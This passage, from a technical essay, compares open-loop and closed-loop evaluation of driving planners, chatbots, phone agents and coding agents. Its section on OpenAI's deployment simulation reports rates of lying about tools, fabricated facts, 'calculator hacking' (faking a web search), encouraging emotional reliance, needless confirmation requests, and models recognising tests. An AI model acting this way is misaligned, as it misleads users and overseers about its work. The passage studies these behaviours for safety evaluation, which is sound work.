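| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 83.0 | 91.3 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 88.6 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 66.8 | 84.3 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 76.2 | 82.3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 73.9 | 81.8 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 61.7 | 81.9 |
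| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 60.0 | 78.7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 45.8 | 78.8 |

Multiplying the collision, road and progress scores together ranked the systems equally well. The safety margin and comfort scores added nothing here, probably because they were similar for all eight systems. The progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for the collision score. All eight systems had collision scores of about 98 percent or higher, so they differed little on that measure.

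The PDM Score put three pairs of systems in the wrong order, and two of those pairs involve SafeDrive, which ranks third by PDM Score but fifth by driving score, behind VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. Wang and colleagues attribute this to slow driving. SafeDrive had the best scores of all eight systems for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe margin. Caution does little harm over four seconds, but on a whole route a slow car may miss a green light, wait through the red one and run out of time. It may also never find a gap in traffic that it rates as safe.

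This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it applies to SafeDrive is weak. The two systems that overtook SafeDrive on Bench2Drive made less progress than it did on NAVSIM. The version of Bench2Drive used here also moves minimum-speed infractions into a separate efficiency score and allows more time per route, which should remove much of the penalty for driving slowly. SafeDrive might still be slow only when other vehicles react to it, which its efficiency score would help to check. Some of the difference could also be noise, since one system's driving score can vary by about five points between runs. SafeDrive trails Hydra-NeXt by seven points and VADv2 by nine.

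The correlations of −0.36 and 0.90 come from different sets of systems and different versions of the driving score, which also limits the comparison between them. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both sets. The PDM Score ranks these three correctly, while distance from the recorded path reverses their order. This agrees with the larger comparison, though three systems are very few. The correlation of 0.90 is itself imprecise because it comes from only eight systems, and the true value could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. It also doesn't show that raising a system's PDM Score would make it drive better, since the results came from published tables and the systems differ in their cameras, networks and training data.

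Closed-loop scores aren't a perfect standard either. Hydra-NeXt's driving score is 65.9 with a penalty for slow driving and 73.9 without it. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that Bench2Drive's comfort score depends mainly on implementation details and on how the evaluator divides a drive into segments.

### Adding states near the recorded ones

The PDM Score is a better measure than distance, but it still tests planners on states from the human's recorded drive. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) adds artificial states near the human's path to approximate those a planner might reach by itself, without running a full simulation.

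The researchers prepare the artificial states before testing any planner. For each recorded moment, they find where the human driver was four seconds later and choose positions around that point. The positions are spaced half a metre apart sideways, up to two metres to either side, and five metres apart along the road, over the whole distance the car could have covered. They give each position a realistic heading and recent motion taken from other human drives. They discard positions that already break a rule, such as those off the road, then reconstruct the scene in three dimensions and render what the car's cameras would have shown from each remaining position. This takes one to two hours per scene.

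The test itself has four steps:

1. The planner receives the real recorded moment and outputs a four-second path.
2. A simulator moves the car along this path among reacting vehicles, gives it a score $s_1$ and records the endpoint $\hat{x}$.
3. The planner outputs another four-second path from each artificial position $x^i$, and the simulator gives each of these paths a score $s_2^i$.
4. The evaluator averages the second set of scores, giving more weight to positions near $\hat{x}$, and multiplies the average by $s_1$.

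The scores come from an extended version of the PDM Score. The weights are

$$\hat{w}^i=\frac{w^i}{\sum_j w^j},\qquad w^i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the final score is $s_1\sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i$.

The weights turn a fixed set of states into a rough sample of each planner's own state distribution. A planner that drifts to the left is scored mostly on how well it recovers from positions on the left. With $\sigma^2=0.1$ and distances in metres, a position half a metre from the endpoint gets 29 percent of the weight of one at the endpoint. But the weights always add up to one, so even if every position is far from the endpoint, the nearest gets most of the weight. A planner that strays well outside the prepared area is therefore tested in a state it wouldn't have reached.

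To check the method, Cao and colleagues compared several open-loop scores with nuPlan's eight-second closed-loop score for 83 planners. Average distance from the human driver's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. A version of the PDM Score computed only on the recorded moments had a correlation of 0.83, accounting for about 70 percent of the variation in closed-loop scores. Adding the artificial states raised the correlation to 0.89 and the share of variation accounted for to about 80 percent.

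This comparison is better evidence of where the gap comes from than the Bench2Drive one, because every score here is compared with the same closed-loop standard. Changing what the test measures closed most of the gap, even with the planner still starting from the human's states, and changing those states closed some of the rest. The two effects aren't fully separate, since the PDM Score also follows each path for four seconds and so captures a few of its consequences. The PDM Score is also modelled on nuPlan's closed-loop score, which probably helps it predict that score in particular.

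The 83 planners ranged from ones that held a constant speed to some of the best available. Such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get, so the same test might be much less reliable for choosing between two similar repairs.

A separate check with one camera-based planner shows why the states still matter. The planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on rendered versions of the same views, so rendering lowered its score only slightly. On the artificial positions its score fell to 44.2, although it recognised roads and vehicles there almost as well as in the rendered views. The most likely cause is that the planner, which had learned from human drives, recovered poorly once it was away from the human's path.

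Pseudo-simulation needs about 13 paths from the planner for each scenario, compared with 80 for an eight-second closed-loop run. The planner computes the 13 paths from prepared images, so a computer can process many scenarios at once. But the method evaluates only two steps ahead, and nobody has yet shown that it predicts how a real car would perform.

### Larger models and retrained ones

Open-loop scores may be more useful for improving a single system than comparisons between unrelated systems suggest. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, tested this by changing only the scale of training. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, they trained models of the same design on 447,000 hours of driving, using different amounts of computing power. Models trained with more computing power predicted recorded driving more accurately and failed less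 often in 30-second closed-loop simulations. Both improvements roughly followed a power law. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern when the amount of training data increased.

The Waymo result depends partly on the human benchmark. A simulated drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human had, so two of the three kinds of failure are departures from the benchmark. The researchers also adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, which removed one common reason for open-loop and closed-loop scores to diverge.

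The scores can disagree even when planners share a design, as the IDM planner's lower acceleration shows. The kind of change the engineers make probably matters more. More computing power tends to improve a model's decisions in many situations, while a repair may improve the measured behaviour and damage something else.

Retraining can raise a planner's open-loop score while lowering its closed-loop score. DiffusionDriveV2 is a planner that its developers made by retraining DiffusionDrive with reinforcement learning, using an open-loop score as the reward. It scores higher than the original on NAVSIM. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran both planners in closed loop for eight seconds on scenes derived from NAVSIM. The original's driving score was 43.3 and the retrained version's was 29.8, mostly because the retrained version covered 46 percent of the route, compared with 61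 percent for the original. The retrained version also did worse when the other vehicles reacted to it and when they behaved dangerously.

The images might explain part of this, because both planners learned from real photographs and BridgeSim uses computer-generated ones. Zhao and colleagues largely corrected for the unfamiliar images, but this alone didn't prevent failures in closed loop. They attributed most of the remaining gap to how the planners choose among candidate paths, which they have learned to score as if the car would follow each one to the end and nothing unexpected would happen.

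They also found that open-loop scores predicted closed-loop performance reasonably well over 4 seconds, the length of the planned path, but much less well over 8, 12 and 16 seconds. *NAVSIM* had similarly found a higher correlation when the closed-loop runs were shortened from 15 seconds to 4. The theory of compounding error would suggest both results.

Tests on isolated moments also don't measure whether a system is consistent from one moment to the next. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, studied programs that predict where other vehicles will go and pass the predictions to a planner. More accurate predictions on recorded data did not always lead to better driving, and versions with up to 86 percent fewer parameters sometimes produced driving that was as good or better. One reason is that the planner acts on a continuous stream of predictions. If these keep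 changing, the car may respond to each change, even if each prediction is fairly accurate on its own.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends treating a retrained driving system's open-loop scores only as supporting evidence, because they cannot measure recovery from errors or interaction with other drivers. Retraining is often meant to improve these abilities.

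## Language models scored on earlier models' conversations and on recorded tasks

A chatbot's state is the conversation so far, and its action is the next reply. The conversation includes the chatbot's earlier replies and the user's responses to them, so two models that answer differently will soon face different messages. An evaluator who has a new model write the next reply in conversations that people had with an older model is doing reference-state evaluation, with the older model as the benchmark policy. Agents that operate phones can be tested in a similar way, on the screens a person reached while recording a task.

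### Replaying conversations before a release

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses replayed conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method, called Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). It has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
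2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another language model grade every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The forecast scores the new model on the older model's states, and the check after release scores it on its own. Both measure harm, whereas most driving comparisons change the measure as well as the states.

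The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results.

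They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4 they registered forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered final ones six weeks later, after release but before looking at the real rates.

Real conversations also have an advantage over invented test prompts, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each conversation came from a test, it flagged 5.4 percent of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1 percent of simulated ones and at least 98.9 percent of those from conventional tests.

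### How accurate the forecasts were

For harmful content, the researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54 percent).

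Three of the baseline's six misses involve extremist content, where its measured rate was zero before and after each release, so it predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the baseline seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the baseline 16.

The simulation also predicts how often each behaviour occurs. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

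A high correlation is easy to get here because some behaviours are about a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this previous-rate forecast, but the results didn't support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The average gives most weight to common behaviours, including fabricated facts, which the simulation underestimated by more than half. If that behaviour were excluded, the simulation would have been more accurate on average than the forecast.

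| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

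*Rates per 100,000 replies.*

The simulation beat the previous-rate forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the nine whose rates changed less. This difference is partly to be expected, because a forecast of no change has to be wrong when the rate changes. Nobody knows before release which behaviours' rates will change a lot.

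The largest prediction error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. GPT-5.4 did this about 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. The simulation predicted a rate well below GPT-5.2's, but the rate tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

Replaying conversations can still reveal that such a behaviour exists. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their audit would have caught it before that model's release. It was the only new form of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so this result is little evidence of how often the audit would miss a new form.

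### Separating the effect of the states

A forecast can be wrong because the older model's conversations differ from the new model's, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions the new model runs in. To separate these errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 twice in the same simulation after its release, once continuing GPT-5.2's conversations and once continuing its own.

Let $r(5.4\to5.2)$ and $r(5.4\to5.4)$ be the rates of a behaviour in the two runs, and let $r(5.4)$ be the rate in real use. Then

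$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)} .$$

The left side is the full forecast error. The first factor on the right compares the same model, graders and simulation on two sets of conversations, so it isolates the effect of whose states the evaluator uses. The second factor compares the simulation with real use on the same conversations. The first factor is the most direct measurement of the state effect in any of the studies so far, because the driving and hotel experiments also changed other things.

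The choice of conversations changed each behaviour's rate by at most a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the simulation itself must therefore account for an error of at least a factor of eight. The researchers suspect that most of this error arose because they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Errors from the two sources can also offset each other, so a forecast may be accurate by luck.

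The factor of 2.5 includes more than the effect of GPT-5.4's own earlier replies. Its conversations took place later than GPT-5.2's, so people may have been asking about different things. Chance also affects forecasts of rare behaviours. The forecast for extremist content, 1.3 per 100,000, is based on only two or three replies. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are successive versions of one product, and a model less like its predecessor might change conversations more. Even between these two, a 2.5-fold error could hide many of the changes an evaluator wants to detect.

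Using newer conversations might reduce the error. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think recent data might have been better. Updates to the models' standing instructions could also explain some of the weekly variation. In its later report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI warns that user traffic and its processing of the data drift over time.

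### Why one reply can be enough

These forecasts were far from perfect, but they predicted real use better than reference-state D1 predicted the hotel's revenue. One reason is that the graders check for harm rather than similarity to the older model. Two good answers to a question rarely use the same words, so a similarity score would falsely flag almost every conversation.

The quantity being forecast is also simpler. A hotel's revenue depends on what happens after each price, whereas the graders judge each reply by itself. Let $h(s)$ be the chance that the new model gives a bad reply when the conversation so far is $s$. The forecast and the real rate are

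$$\text{forecast}=\sum_s d_b(s)\,h(s),\qquad \text{real rate}=\sum_s d_r(s)\,h(s),$$

where $d_b$ is the distribution of the older model's conversations and $d_r$ is that of the new model's. Generating one reply to each conversation estimates $h$ directly, without any need to know how the conversation would continue. If the simulation is faithful, the only remaining error comes from the difference between $d_b$ and $d_r$. If no kind of conversation becomes more than $k$ times as common under the new model, the real rate can be at most $k$ times the forecast.

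People write half of each conversation, and the opening message comes before the model has said anything. This probably keeps $d_b$ and $d_r$ fairly close in ordinary chat. Williams and colleagues also found in early experiments that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The method should fail when one bad reply makes another much more likely. Suppose the new model lies about its tools in 10 of every 100,000 replies when the conversation contains no earlier lie, and in 1,000 of every 100,000 when it does. If 1 percent of the older model's conversations contain such a lie, the forecast is about 20 per 100,000. If 5 percent of the new model's own conversations contain one, the real rate is about 60 per 100,000.

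Emotional reliance seems likely to build up in this way. The forecast for it was too low by a factor of three, though the simulation must account for at least part of that error. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI ran closed-loop tests of mental health and emotional reliance, using simulated users whose messages depend on the model's replies.

OpenAI says the simulation cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Running the same number of the new model's own conversations would have the same limit.

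### Conversations from 2023 and 2024

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private data, but they can replay public conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which users shared in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They date from April 2023 to May 2024, so the users' requests and the models' replies may both differ from today's.

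Forecasts based on WildChat were worse than those based on recent private data, but still useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 64 percent of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll studied five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between forecast and real rates. They report that raw errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours linked to tools and longer tasks than for the others. The average error across all eight misaligned behaviours, including those six, was a factor of 3.6, so the larger figure is probably due to a few extreme cases or a different way of calculating the error. Still, WildChat is a poor source of states for such tasks, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations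 have at most two user messages.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial multi-turn conversations, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They suggest that both tests may mainly reflect general quality, such as how well a model follows instructions and avoids making things up, so the correlation might not mean that single replies reveal a lot about behaviour in longer exchanges.

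### Agents that use tools

When a model writes software or manages files, its earlier actions shape much more of the state. It might read the wrong file, change it and then run a program that depends on the change. A recorded conversation contains the results of the older model's commands, but the new model may issue different commands. Running an unreleased model's commands on live systems could cause the harm that the evaluator wants to predict.

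Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. The new model, GPT-5.5, received everything up to the last user message and then produced the whole final turn, including any tool calls. This turn is a closed-loop run that starts from a recorded state.

The imitation needed a lot of help to be realistic. The researchers gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They showed another model pairs of real and simulated endings and asked it which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without this help and 49.5 percent with it, close to the 50 percent expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

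When GPT-5.4 continued its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were close to those in real use. This comparison tests the simulation but not the effect of replacing one model's states with another's. The original conversation is also less helpful when the new model takes a very different route, which is when the evaluator needs the simulation most. OpenAI later included forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal traffic in its safety report on GPT-5.6.

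### Matching taps and finishing tasks

Tests of agents that operate phones often measure *step accuracy*. The agent receives a goal and one screen from a recording of a person achieving it, then chooses an action, such as tapping a button. The action counts as correct if it is close enough to the person's. Step accuracy therefore measures similarity on the benchmark's states, with the person as the benchmark.

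In *DigiData*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared it with success in live runs. They gave agents 309 goals in 37 Android apps, and people watched each run and judged whether the agent had reached the goal.

| Agent | Step accuracy (%) | Live success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.2 | 39.2 |
| DigiData 1B | 67.6 | 35.0 |
| DigiData 8B | 70.7 | 42.1 |
| DigiData 3B | 70.7 | 44.3 |
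| DigiData 8B, trained to explain its actions | 72.8 | 47.3 |

The researchers trained four DigiData agents on recorded demonstrations. The smallest agent matched people's actions far more often than Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose model, but finished fewer tasks. The two did about equally well in apps that appeared in the DigiData recordings. In unfamiliar kinds of app, the small agent finished 18 percent of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL 41 percent. The small agent had probably learned the demonstrators' habits without learning enough to find its way around a new app.

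This is the only clear reversal in the table. Repeated runs of one agent varied by 0.4 points, so the reversal probably holds for these goals, but a gap of four points could disappear with different goals. Sun and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.72 between step accuracy and human judgements of live runs. Rankings by language models that judged the live runs correlated more strongly with the human judgements, at 0.83 to 0.94.

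All six agents had a lower success rate than step accuracy, but this gap alone doesn't show that recorded tests overstate the agents' ability, because a task takes several steps. The DigiData demonstrations average about nine. If mismatches were independent, an agent that matched each step 70.7 percent of the time would match all nine in only about 4 percent of tasks. The two agents with that step accuracy finished more than 40 percent, so many of their mismatches must have been harmless or easy to undo.

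In *UItron*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a stricter recorded test underrates agents. They scored agents on 109 recorded tasks in Chinese phone apps, counting a task as a success only if every action matched the recording. They then ran 86 of the tasks live, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Agent | Recorded step accuracy (%) | Every recorded step matched (%) | Live success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
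| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.4 | 29.3 | 38.9 |
| UItron-7B | 82.7 | 40.5 | 44.4 |
| UItron-72B | 84.1 | 47.4 | 54.1 |

The tasks average five steps, and the share of perfect matches is close to what independent errors would produce. For UI-TARS, 0.774 to the fifth power is 28 percent. Zeng and colleagues attribute the higher live scores to the agents' ability to recover from mistakes, such as by returning to the previous screen after a wrong tap. The matching rule probably contributes too, because it counts a different but valid route as a failure.

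The size of the gap is uncertain. The live test left out 23 tasks, mostly because of login problems, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some runs. The researchers also used versions of UItron with extra training for live tests, so only UI-TARS was the same agent in both tests. Its 10-point gap is the largest, but with about 100 tasks, it could be partly due to chance.

The two studies are consistent. Step accuracy is higher than live success because one mistake can ruin a task. The share of perfect matches is lower than live success because many mismatches don't ruin the task. Neither number is a good estimate of how often an agent will succeed, but in the UItron study the agents rank in the same order on all three measures.

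### Keeping the agent's own history

An agent's state also includes the history of what it has done so far. A recorded test normally builds this history from the person's actions, so an agent that reasons before acting never sees its own earlier reasoning. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called *semi-online evaluation* in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*. If the agent's action matches the recording, that action and the agent's reasoning go into the history; otherwise, the person's action does. The screens still come from the recording.

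Giving the agent its own history makes the test more realistic while the agent is on the recorded path, but cannot show what the agent would do after leaving that path. For the eight models in the main comparison, step accuracy rose by 0.05 to 3.7 percentage points, averaged over five sets of tasks. The agent's own history mostly helped on steps where the agent had often chosen wrongly, and slightly reduced accuracy where it had been reliable.

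Qu and colleagues then compared both kinds of step accuracy with six models' live success on AndroidWorld, a separate set of phone tasks. The semi-online score accounted for 62 percent of the variation in live success, and the ordinary score for 48 percent. Their rank correlations with live success were 0.77 and 0.66, respectively.

The two tests differ in rank correlation only because of one pair of models. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking succeeds on 52 percent of live tasks and Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 13 percent, yet the ordinary test ranks the weaker model higher. The semi-online test corrects this by giving Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking a score of 57.66, but the paper's main results list its semi-online score as 54.84, which would leave it behind Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With that figure, the two tests rank all six models identically, and the semi-online score accounts for 54 percent of the variation. Qu and colleagues describe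 their method as an approximation of live tests and not a substitute for them, and even their more favourable figure supports that description.

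## Why a reference-state test is a stress test and not a measure of success

A phone agent can finish its task after tapping a different button from the person in the recording, and a hotel policy that scores well in its benchmark's states can still lose money. Zhu and Chang therefore call reference-state D1 a "counterfactual behavioral stress test" and don't use it as their main measure of success. It is like a crash test, which shows what happens to a car in a given collision but not how often the car will crash.

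### What a failure means and what a pass means

By the performance difference lemma, the return lost to a disagreement in one state depends on how often the repaired policy reaches that state, how much probability it moves to other actions there, and how much worse those actions are. A reference-state test measures only how much probability moves. If the policy never reaches the state, the disagreement doesn't lower its return, however bad the other actions are.

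A failure therefore shows how the policy will act if something puts it in that state. For a price table this is certain, because the evaluator has looked up the price, but it doesn't show whether the failure matters. The language model's hotel policy disagreed with the benchmark on at least 60 percent of the benchmark's days and still earned almost the same revenue. It may seldom have reached the states where they disagreed, or its prices there may have been about as good, and we can't tell which from the published scores.

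A pass covers less than it seems to. The four-day hotel's price table has 52 cells, one for each day and each number of rooms from 0 to 12, and the benchmark passes through four of them. A repaired policy that leaves this path soon runs on prices that nobody has checked. Only perfect state-by-state agreement rules this out. (Tree search's false pass in the hotel probably had another cause as well, the grouping of states into regions.)

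### Faults that running the policy cannot reveal

Running the repaired policy supplies the right states in the right proportions, but it cannot test rules the policy never uses. Zhu and Chang could score only 55 of their 72 combinations of component and demand level, and they lost one of those when they required enough visits in matching batches from a second run. They recorded the 18 missing combinations as "no score" instead of "no fault", because a component nobody has seen in use might be broken.

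They then planted one-step price faults, like those in their study of grouped records, in the remaining 54. They chose which cells to alter either at random or by favouring the ones the policy visited most.

| Share of the component's visits affected | 15% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected, cells chosen at random | 0 | 17 | 37 | 52 | 54 |
| Detected, busy cells favoured | 0 | 13 | 35 | 49 | 54 |

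*Number of combinations, out of 54, in which the fault produced a consistent change.*

Zhu and Chang chose cells in two ways, which let them compare two measures of a fault's size. One is the share of the component's cells that the fault alters. The other is *affected traffic*, the share of the component's normal visits that fall in those cells. A fault in a few busy cells has high affected traffic but alters only a small share of the cells.

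Zhu and Chang fitted one statistical model to each measure and compared how much probability the models gave to the results that actually occurred. The traffic model typically gave the actual result a probability about 13 percent higher (95 percent interval 6 to 21 percent). On a natural logarithmic scale, the difference is 0.1264 nats per row (0.0593 to 0.1918), where a row is one combination of component, demand level, fault size and fault type.

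These numbers apply to grouped records from one simulator. An evaluator who logged every price and knew the correct one could spot a fault after a single visit, but without any visits even a complete log would not help. Zhu and Chang also warn that unscored components may be the ones that handle rare conditions or serve small groups of users, so faults that affect those users could go unexamined indefinitely. Reference-state tests can fill some of these gaps.

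### Taking over in the middle of a run

*Relay evaluation* shows whether a policy could cope from a benchmark's state, because the policy takes over there and keeps acting. Looking up one action in that state doesn't show this. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested relay evaluation on four simulated robots. For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four methods, 160 agents in all.

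Every agent made 200 runs. Lan and colleagues kept the better half, took five states from each run, and had the other agents for that robot continue from them. An agent failed if its robot fell over within a set number of steps. The researchers used states from good runs because no policy can recover from some states, such as one where the robot is already toppling. They call a state *controllable* if at least one good run passes through it with enough steps remaining.

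The table gives failure rates for two widely used training methods, PPO and SAC.

| Robot | PPO, own runs | PPO, taking over from another PPO agent | SAC, own runs | SAC, taking over from another SAC agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Each humanoid agent kept its balance by holding the upper body in a fixed posture, but the posture differed even between agents trained by the same method. An agent that took over had to move the robot from the previous agent's posture into its own without falling, which it had never practised. The ant has four legs and rarely falls, so PPO agents failed less than 5 percent of the time whichever kind of agent they took over from. The difference between the robots fits the theory of compounding error, in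 which an unfamiliar state does little damage if the system is easy to stabilise.

The agents' own estimates of future reward partly predicted failure. When a SAC agent took over the humanoid from another SAC agent, its estimate averaged 103 in the states where it went on to fall and 305 in those where it didn't, compared with about 590 in its own states. The estimates for the first two groups overlap a lot, so a low estimate is a reason to look closer but doesn't reliably predict a fall.

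Relay evaluation uses the benchmark's states, as reference-state D1 does, but it scores the points a repair earns from those states rather than how closely the repair resembles the benchmark. When each of the three repairs takes over from the benchmark halfway through the 50-step track, Repair A earns an average of 14.5 points over the remaining 25 steps, Repair B earns 23.9, and Repair C earns 25, the same as the benchmark. Reference-state D1, however, gives A and B the same score and ranks C last.

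Relay evaluation still doesn't measure ordinary performance. Anyone who ranked the walking agents by their relay results would have rejected PPO agents that never fell in their own runs.

Before Lan and colleagues, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran similar tests in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested agents on the video game Amidar with "agent swaps", in which one agent takes over partway through another's game, and "human starts", an older method in which the agent takes over from a person. They also altered the game directly, in one example by filling in a single line on the board before play began. The agent's reward fell to about a tenth of what it had been, even though the change brought the player slightly closer to finishing the level.

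Later work has mostly tried to explain such failures. Suau and colleagues named one cause *policy confounding* in *Bad Habits* (2023). According to *Breaking Habits* (2025), an agent's own behaviour creates correlations between what it sees and what it should do, and the agent learns shortcuts that work only on the paths it usually takes. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports a recent example from drone racing, in which drones trained on a single track had in effect memorised one flight. One crashed when the researchers added a gate along its usual route. Another turned right on a new track, apparently because its training track had begun with a right turn, and also crashed.

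*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing a repair. The researchers ran a trained policy 100 times in a simulated building to find which rooms it could reach. They then started a retrained version from ten random positions in each of those rooms. The original policy's runs determined the rooms but not the exact positions, so this is only partly a relay.

### Language models that inherit unfinished work

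Relays are now common with language models because services switch models mid-task. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had nine models write the last reply in conversations that another model had begun, and compared the results with conversations in which the same model wrote every reply. In three-turn conversations where the user kept adding instructions, switching changed the success rate by anywhere from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of 13. The change was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairs of models, compared with about four expected by chance. Some of the larger gains may only reflect a stronger model's earlier replies, since the score depends partly on how well those replies followed the instructions.

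A final reply is still only one action. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model take over coding tasks that a cheaper one had started and work on them to the end. With two Claude models, the cheaper one alone solved 60.7 percent of the tasks, the stronger one alone 79.2 percent, and the stronger one after a takeover 69.2 percent. The takeover recovered 47 percent of the stronger model's advantage, compared with 36 percent for two GPT models.

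Part of the problem was the cheaper model's record of its work. When the stronger model inherited the edited files without that record, it recovered 64 percent of its advantage in the Claude pair and 84 percent in the GPT pair. But removing the record made the results worse when the cheaper model took over from the stronger one. A relay test of a language model therefore needs to include the same history as a real handover.

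*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) used a harsher kind of starting state, work that one coding agent had submitted as complete but that failed hidden tests. Five other agents received this work with the original request and no hint that anything was wrong. In the tasks based on DeepSWE, a set of long programming problems, the typical starting state already passed 98.4 percent of its tests. Yet the agents succeeded 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points less often than when they started the same tasks from scratch.

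The ranking also changed, with GLM-5.3-Flash scoring 68.9 percent to Qwen-3.8-Flash's 51.1 from a clean start, but 15.4 percent to Qwen's 30.6 after a takeover. In most failed attempts, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the beginning, although the agents could pass most of those tests from a clean start. Li and colleagues call this *acceptance bias*, meaning that an agent relies on the inherited work to decide what remains to be done instead of checking that work against the request.

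These starting states are failures that look finished, whereas Lan and colleagues chose states from successful runs, so the two sets of results describe different kinds of takeover. In both, an agent's ordinary success rate poorly predicted how well it did from a state it had not reached itself.

A narrow test in the inherited state doesn't measure success either. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models the same recorded work. With structured notes on that work, Claude Sonnet 5 was best at finding the relevant code, but GPT-5.4 was best at continuing other tasks consistently with earlier decisions. The gap between them was small, and the second set of tasks was artificial.

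### When the benchmark's states become the policy's own

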